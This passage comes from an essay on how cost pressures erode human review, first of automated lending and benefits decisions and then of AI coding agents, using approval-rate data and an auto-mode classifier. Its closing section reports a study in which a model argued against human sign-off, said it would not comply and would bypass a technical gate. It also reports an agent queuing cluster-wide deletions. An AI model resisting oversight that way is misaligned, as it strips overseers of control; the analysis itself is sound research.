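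These rates show that a strong cost limit cannot protect a duty by itself, although they do not measure how often employers wrongly refuse, because parties often settle the clearer cases. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, companies similarly avoided human review without arguing about expense. They relied instead on the word "solely", which limits the article to decisions based only on automated processing.

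Disability law also has not settled whether a cost limit applies to each request separately or to all of them together. Employers usually consider accommodations one at a time, and Porter, in *Cumulative Hardship*, could find no disability case in which a court discussed the combined cost of many accommodations. A lender may receive thousands of requests for human review, so a rule on review would need to specify whether the lender may add their costs together. If each review must be counted separately, the limit never applies to a large company. Even the combined cost can be modest. Spending six minutes on each of Equifax's disputes would cost about $27.5 million a year, roughly half of 1 per cent of its revenue.

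### Canada's fixed tiers

Canada's federal government sorts its automated decision systems into four impact levels before they go into use. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software may decide alone at Levels I and II, where the effects of a decision are usually reversible and brief. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where the effects can be hard to reverse or permanent.

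The rule has no exception for cost. It also avoids the main weakness of Article 22. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive covers systems that only assist an official as well as those that replace one. A department therefore cannot avoid the rule by adding a person to the process.

But the department assigns the level itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions such as audit trails and appeal procedures. A system that scores 95 points for risk, or 56 per cent of the maximum, is in Level III. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the marks for precautions, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. That lowers the score to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, and puts the system in Level II, where a human does not have to make the decision.

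Rewarding precautions is sensible, but in this example a department that does its paperwork well is allowed to remove the most important one. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest score for any question they cannot answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower the level too. Cost can influence these answers without appearing in the rule. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a blog post by a software vendor, notes that the 2025 federal budget planned to cut about 40,000 public service jobs. A department that is losing staff has a reason to prefer Level II.

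Departments have been slow to comply. By 2024, five years after the directive began, they had published only 18 impact assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. In November 2025, the government launched a public register that listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Comparing the two numbers would exaggerate the failure, because many of the listed systems are prototypes or internal tools that may not need an assessment.

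The register does not show whether the people at the higher levels really make the decisions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that they describe the technology but systematically obscure the discretion and training of the staff who use it. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026). Button says that nobody independent enforces the directive or checks the scores, and that it does not cover Canada's tax agency, one of the largest users of automated decisions. Canada has kept cost out of the text of its rule but has not shown that people still review decisions in practice.

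### Comparing the design choices

Legislators who want to keep a cost limit can combine it with other rules. The table compares how six such rules would affect open refusals and rubber-stamping.

| Design choice | Effect on refusals based on cost | Effect on rubber-stamping | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer must prove its case to an outsider | Strong, if the outsider asks | None | Evidence for refusals |
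| Minimum that cost cannot remove | Strong for the decisions it covers | May increase it | Reviews that change nothing |
| Random audits | Indirect, by supplying the error rate | Strong | Auditors' time |
| Published request and reversal rates | Weak | Weak without audits | Record-keeping |
| Stay of the decision during review | Makes delay expensive | May increase it | Payments to people who do not qualify |
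| Periodic re-justification | Strong, if it uses new data | None by itself | A fresh assessment each time |

Werner lost because it had to produce evidence and had none. But a burden of proof achieves little if the person judging the evidence trusts the organisation anyway. In Shu's earlier set of cases, judges discussed the employer's own judgment 20 times and, in Shu's assessment, deferred to it too much in 12 of them. Documenting a refusal may also cost more than doing the review. A regulator could reduce that expense by letting a lender prove its case once for a whole class of decisions. Lenders would then probably submit the same consultant's report with the names changed, so the regulator would have to test some of the figures.

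**A law can set a minimum of human review that cost cannot remove.** Britain's new Article 22C does this, and Hogan Lovells explains that the reviewer must have the authority, competence and discretion to change the outcome. The Colorado attorney general's August draft would come close to a minimum for basic needs such as housing. A minimum is the surest protection against open refusal, but it gives an organisation that cannot refuse a reason to provide a reviewer in name only. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* notes that British employers did this under the old Article 22, according to a report for which the Information Commissioner's Office spoke to 30 of them.

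A firm could also withdraw the service. Suppose a lender makes 6,000 loans of $200 a year and refuses 4,000 applicants. If 2 per cent of those refused ask for a review, and each review costs the lender $30, the total is $2,400, or 40 cents per loan made. If half of them ask, perhaps because free software writes the request, the cost rises to $10 per loan. That could exceed the profit on a $200 loan, and the lender might stop offering such loans, which would hurt the 6,000 people it used to accept. The risk of withdrawal is therefore small while few people ask, and much greater for small decisions than for mortgages or medical care. This is a good reason to reserve the minimum for decisions that do serious harm.

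**Random audits.** Of these measures, only audits reveal errors nobody has contested, as the federal inspector general's sample of Medicare Advantage refusals did. Audits are also cheap. If the invented lender's software makes the wrong decision for about 8 per cent of the 20,000 people who ask for review, a random sample of 400 would usually estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. At $100 per careful check, the sample would cost $40,000, compared with $600,000 for reviewing everyone.

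The sample could also expose the cause of the errors. If 1,000 of the 20,000 have an old debt that the software misreads, about 20 of them would appear among the 400, and the software would have wrongly refused about 16. Those 16 would be half of the 32 errors an auditor could expect to find, so the pattern would be hard to miss. The audit fails if the lender chooses the files, or if the auditor sees only the data that misled the software. People outside the sample also get no remedy unless the lender must then look for others with the same problem.

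**Published request and reversal rates.** Medicare Advantage insurers already have to report their appeals, but their high reversal rate has persisted, so public reporting alone does not seem to change much. It could also encourage organisations to lower their reversal rate without making better decisions. A lender could tell reviewers to uphold more loan refusals, or settle strong complaints before they counted as requests. Publishing the audited error rate alongside the request and reversal rates would make this easier to spot. A separate count of reviews refused because of cost would show whether organisations were using an escape clause more often.

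**A stay during review.** A stay requires an organisation to leave things as they were until it finishes a review, so the organisation pays for delay instead of the person affected. Suppose an agency decides to stop payments of $600 a month to 1,000 people, and is wrong about 100 of them. If everyone asks for review and each review takes two months, a stay costs $1.2 million, of which $1.08 million goes to people who do not qualify. Justice Powell worried about this expense in *Eldridge*. But if the agency hired enough reviewers to finish in one month, it would save $600,000 in payments, so the stay gives it a financial reason to hire them. The agency would save even more if reviewers rushed and upheld cut-offs in two minutes, so a stay needs audits alongside it.

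**Periodic re-justification.** American federal agencies must renew their waivers under M-25-21 every year. Canada's Treasury Board reviews its directive every two years, but departments choose how often to review their own impact assessments. Without a schedule, a weak standard can last for decades. In the religious accommodation cases, the 1977 standard stayed in place until 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to reconsider it in 2020 and 2021.

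Deployers can end up renewing an exemption by resubmitting last year's form with a new date. To prevent this, a rule could make the exemption expire unless the deployer submits a new audit of its error rate. The deployer would also need to keep some trained reviewers in practice, as airlines do with pilots, because finding that human review is worthwhile again has little effect if nobody is left who can do it.

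## What does this record predict for the oversight of AI agents?

An AI agent, an AI system that can run programs, change files or send messages, may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, whereas a lender's software makes one decision about each applicant. Companies have so far used agents mostly to write software, so most of the evidence on how people supervise them comes from programming. Few laws specify how closely a programmer must check an agent, so here too cost can reduce human review without an escape clause.

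### From one decision to hundreds of actions

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database, and the agent takes 300 steps. An employee could approve the plan at the start, approve every step, watch and interrupt, or inspect the finished database. An employee who inspects only the result can miss harm done along the way. If the agent copied the records to a public website at step 140, the new database would still work. For this reason, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) argue in *Agent-Native Applications* that companies also need to govern the intermediate steps, including the data an agent reads and the work it hands to other agents.

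Unlike a refused loan applicant, the customers in this example cannot request a human review, because they do not know that an agent handled their records. This rules out the cheapest form of human review. The agent can ask for help itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But asking only helps with problems that the agent detects.

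Approval requests also hold up the work the retailer is paying for. At ten seconds each, 300 requests take 50 minutes of the employee's time. If she takes five minutes to notice each one, the agent spends 25 hours waiting. Reviewing a refused loan costs the lender wages but does not hold up other applications.

The cost of checking an agent's work matters more as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If checking takes a tenth as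 long as doing the work by hand, a one-hour task needs 6 minutes of checking and a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours. METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, so software can do some of the checking. A retailer that wants to know whether its agent mishandled customer data has no set of correct answers to compare against.

### How people supervise agents now

Anthropic's study covered millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concluded that people had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

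That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons concern danger. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify the sessions. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks showed some form of human involvement, compared with only 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

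When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always give it. Users accepted 93 per cent of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that people engage more with a proposal for a whole task than with each step of a long one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

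To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, each tester received a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check using an AI model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

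Anthropic published this result to support making the automated check its default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer who could lose a real database. The rate is probably higher among programmers who pay attention to their own projects. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the setting was just as artificial at the start.

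Independent evidence also suggests that programmers check an agent's actions less carefully than its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users encounter more incidents and also approve actions more quickly, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people careful. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

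People are still involved in the work overall. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. That figure measures human involvement, but a programmer can steer a change without reading the commands the agent runs.

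### Four predictions

The cost test applies to an agent's actions if p is the chance that an action is harmful and d is the chance that a person stops it. Suppose one action in 1,000 does $1,000 of damage, and a programmer whose time costs $90 an hour checks every action for ten seconds. Each check costs 25 cents. If she catches 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, each check is worth less than 14 cents, so under the test the company should stop asking her. But suppose software picks out the riskiest 20 actions in every 1,000, and these include half the harmful ones. If she spends two minutes on each of the 20 and catches half the harmful actions among them, each check costs $3 and is worth $12.50.

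The formula therefore predicts that people will stop approving every action and review selected actions or samples instead. This has already begun. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, an automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The software lets most actions through and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, much as a content platform removes posts above a confidence threshold. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

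The record of credit and benefits also suggests that companies will treat a low rejection rate as evidence that checking is unnecessary. A manager who sees users reject 3 per cent of requests may conclude that the agent is nearly always right, but tired testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic avoided this mistake because it saw the high approval rate as a possible sign of inattention and planted dangerous commands to find out. It still reduced human checking, but it measured d first, which few lenders or agencies in the earlier examples did.

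Competition is likely to influence what counts as reasonable. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes, though busier teams may have been more likely to adopt it. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, has a similar mode. A company that approves each action will have to explain its slower work to customers. If it loosens its checks and an accident follows, it can say that it followed common practice. Somebody would have to sue before a court could reject that defence, as Learned Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

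Companies are most likely to undercount rare, severe errors. Suppose one action in a million causes a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $1 per action, which would justify a 25-cent check that prevented even a third of such losses. A company whose agents take 200,000 actions a year has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no such loss that year. If its managers then estimate the risk at zero, it will not help to require that the cost be grossly disproportionate to the benefit before they can skip the check, because any cost is grossly disproportionate to a benefit of zero.

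Each prediction could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | Sign that would refute it |
|---|---|
| People review selected actions or samples instead of every action | Users return to approving each step and keep doing so as tasks get longer |
| Low rejection rates lead companies to check less | Companies cut checks only after planted errors or audits show little loss, and restore them when results worsen |
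| Competitors' practice sets the standard | Courts, insurers or customers regularly require stricter checks than most companies use |
| Companies undercount rare, severe errors | Accident records pooled across companies show losses close to what the companies had expected |

### How far the comparison with loans and benefits holds

A company whose coding agent deletes its database suffers most of the harm itself, unlike a lender that wrongly refuses a loan, so a cost test that counts only the company's own losses still includes much of the damage. This appears to affect how people behave. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less autonomy for AI on work where they were responsible for the outcome. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer experiences, uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four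 sessions at once, but approves actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. This is only one satisfied customer's account, but he is more careful when others are affected, which is the opposite of what the lending example would suggest. Strangers, such as the retailer's customers, may not get the same consideration.

AI reviewers are a more serious challenge to the prediction of erosion, because they reduce the cost of a check. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved. It allowed 116 others, and testers stopped only 6 of those, so adding a human check to auto mode would have caught about 5 per cent of what it missed. Companies that replace inattentive people with a check this good may end up with less human review and fewer accidents. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and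 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions, but its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and users had chosen the mode themselves.

The automated check did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. A user who reviews Claude's actions knows what she meant, which is evidence the software lacks. Anthropic's paid testers could not show this advantage because they had no project of their own. The company says that auto mode does not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

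Asking people less often may also improve their review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending more actions to that reviewer can make the outcome less safe. This finding comes from a simulation using real scored data, so it shows that the effect can happen, but not how many requests a real programmer can handle. By a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, someone who reads 200 requests, catching 17 per cent of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5 per cent after that, catches 8 per cent overall. If software sends her only 20 requests, and these include three-quarters of the dangerous ones, she catches nearly 13 per cent of the total. Both results are poor, but in the second case she reads a tenth as many requests.

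Given these findings and the rise in interruptions among experienced users, a fall in the number of approvals is weak evidence that oversight is eroding. People can supervise actively without approving each step, but they need to be watching, and someone with four sessions open can watch only one at a time.

The problem may also be worse with agents than in lending because thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, which share its faults. Suppose a fault destroys a customer's backups in one task out of 10,000. A company that runs 500 tasks a month will see this about once every 20 months and may assume it was bad luck. If 10,000 such companies use the model, together they suffer 500 losses a month. Only the vendor, or a regulator that collects reports, is likely to notice the pattern. A company deciding how much to check its agents' work will ignore the benefit to other companies,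 much as a lender ignores the later applicants whom a review would help.

Agents also act too quickly for people to interrupt them reliably. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person who was watching but could not approve or refuse commands in advance might not have understood what was happening until the jobs had ended.

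Speed matters most when nobody can undo the action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its business customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million, but only two or three on average in a 300-step task. A company could therefore require human approval for every irreversible action without interrupting the work often. But these actions can be hard to recognise. The estimate relies on Claude's classification, and a series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result, for example when an agent makes a private file public for a minute and someone downloads it.

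### What the new rules say about cost

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that only writes code. Providers will have to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all of these requirements, including the ability to stop the system.

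A provider could use that phrase to argue that some controls cost too much for the risk involved. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's level of autonomy and risks. This conflicts with a simple cost test, because an agent that works longer without help needs more oversight even though overseeing it costs more. Article 14 has no rule for resolving the conflict, and no court has yet had to resolve it.

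These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but earlier that year EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Companies can use the extra time to build better controls, but they also save the cost of compliance while they wait. If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks that agents can complete will grow about twentyfold during the 16-month delay for the listed uses.

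Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, rather than weighing it against productivity (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent following this code would not be allowed to resist a check on the grounds that it would slow the work down.

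The draft is stricter than Article 14 in that respect, but it governs what the model does when somebody intervenes. It would not by itself require Microsoft's customers to pay anyone to monitor the model. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### An agent that argued against human sign-off

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, report an experimental example of the behaviour that Microsoft's ranking is meant to prevent. They trained versions of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on different written principles. One set, based on Aristotle's account of virtue, encouraged the model to judge instructions for itself, while another required it to accept human authority. A control version received only helpfulness training.

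In one scenario, the virtue-trained model decided which of a law firm's documents were privileged and could be withheld from the other side in a lawsuit. Another AI system, playing a junior partner, suggested that a person sign off on every decision. The model offered a trial on 500 documents and argued that full review "would cripple throughput". When asked whether it would comply if sign-off became firm policy, it answered "No" and added that it would flag urgent documents to bypass a technical gate. An AI judge gave it 9 out of 10 for holding on to its autonomy.

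The study's design makes this exchange less alarming than it looks. The researchers had told the model that the managing partner had granted it autonomy because "per-document human review does not scale", and that the firm's strategy depended on working at machine speed, so the model was repeating a cost argument it had been given. The researchers also deliberately gave the junior partner a weak reason for the change, an offhand remark at lunch, and the junior partner asked the model to argue against review.

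Del Pinal and colleagues also printed this conversation as a worked example, but the averages are less striking. Across ten scenarios about oversight, each run twice, the virtue-trained model averaged 6.6 for resistance, the control 6.2 and the subordinate model 5.7. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that training in virtue made the model resist sign-off.

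In a larger test with clearer results, the models read emails saying that a reviewer would have to approve their actions, and could then respond. The control objected in 42 per cent of 480 runs, the virtue-trained model in 36 per cent and the subordinate model in 14 per cent. An objection could be as mild as asking someone to reconsider, which a company might welcome from an employee. But the safety of an agent that readily accepts human control depends on the people who control it. In a separate test, the subordinate model issued the authorisation for a harmful act that its employer had ordered in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 8.5 per cent for the virtue-trained model.

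The law firm's model also made a mistake that human managers make. According to its instructions, associates checked about 2 per cent of its decisions and agreed with 99.1 per cent of those, and it wrote that human review was therefore not "meaningfully altering outcomes". In the firm's largest case, with 412,000 documents, a 0.9 per cent disagreement rate would affect about 3,700 decisions, and the spot checks would find about 74 of them. If reading each document cost $1, and the associates were right whenever they disagreed, full review would pay for itself if the average corrected mistake saved at least $111. Handing a privileged document to an opponent could easily cost a client more than that.
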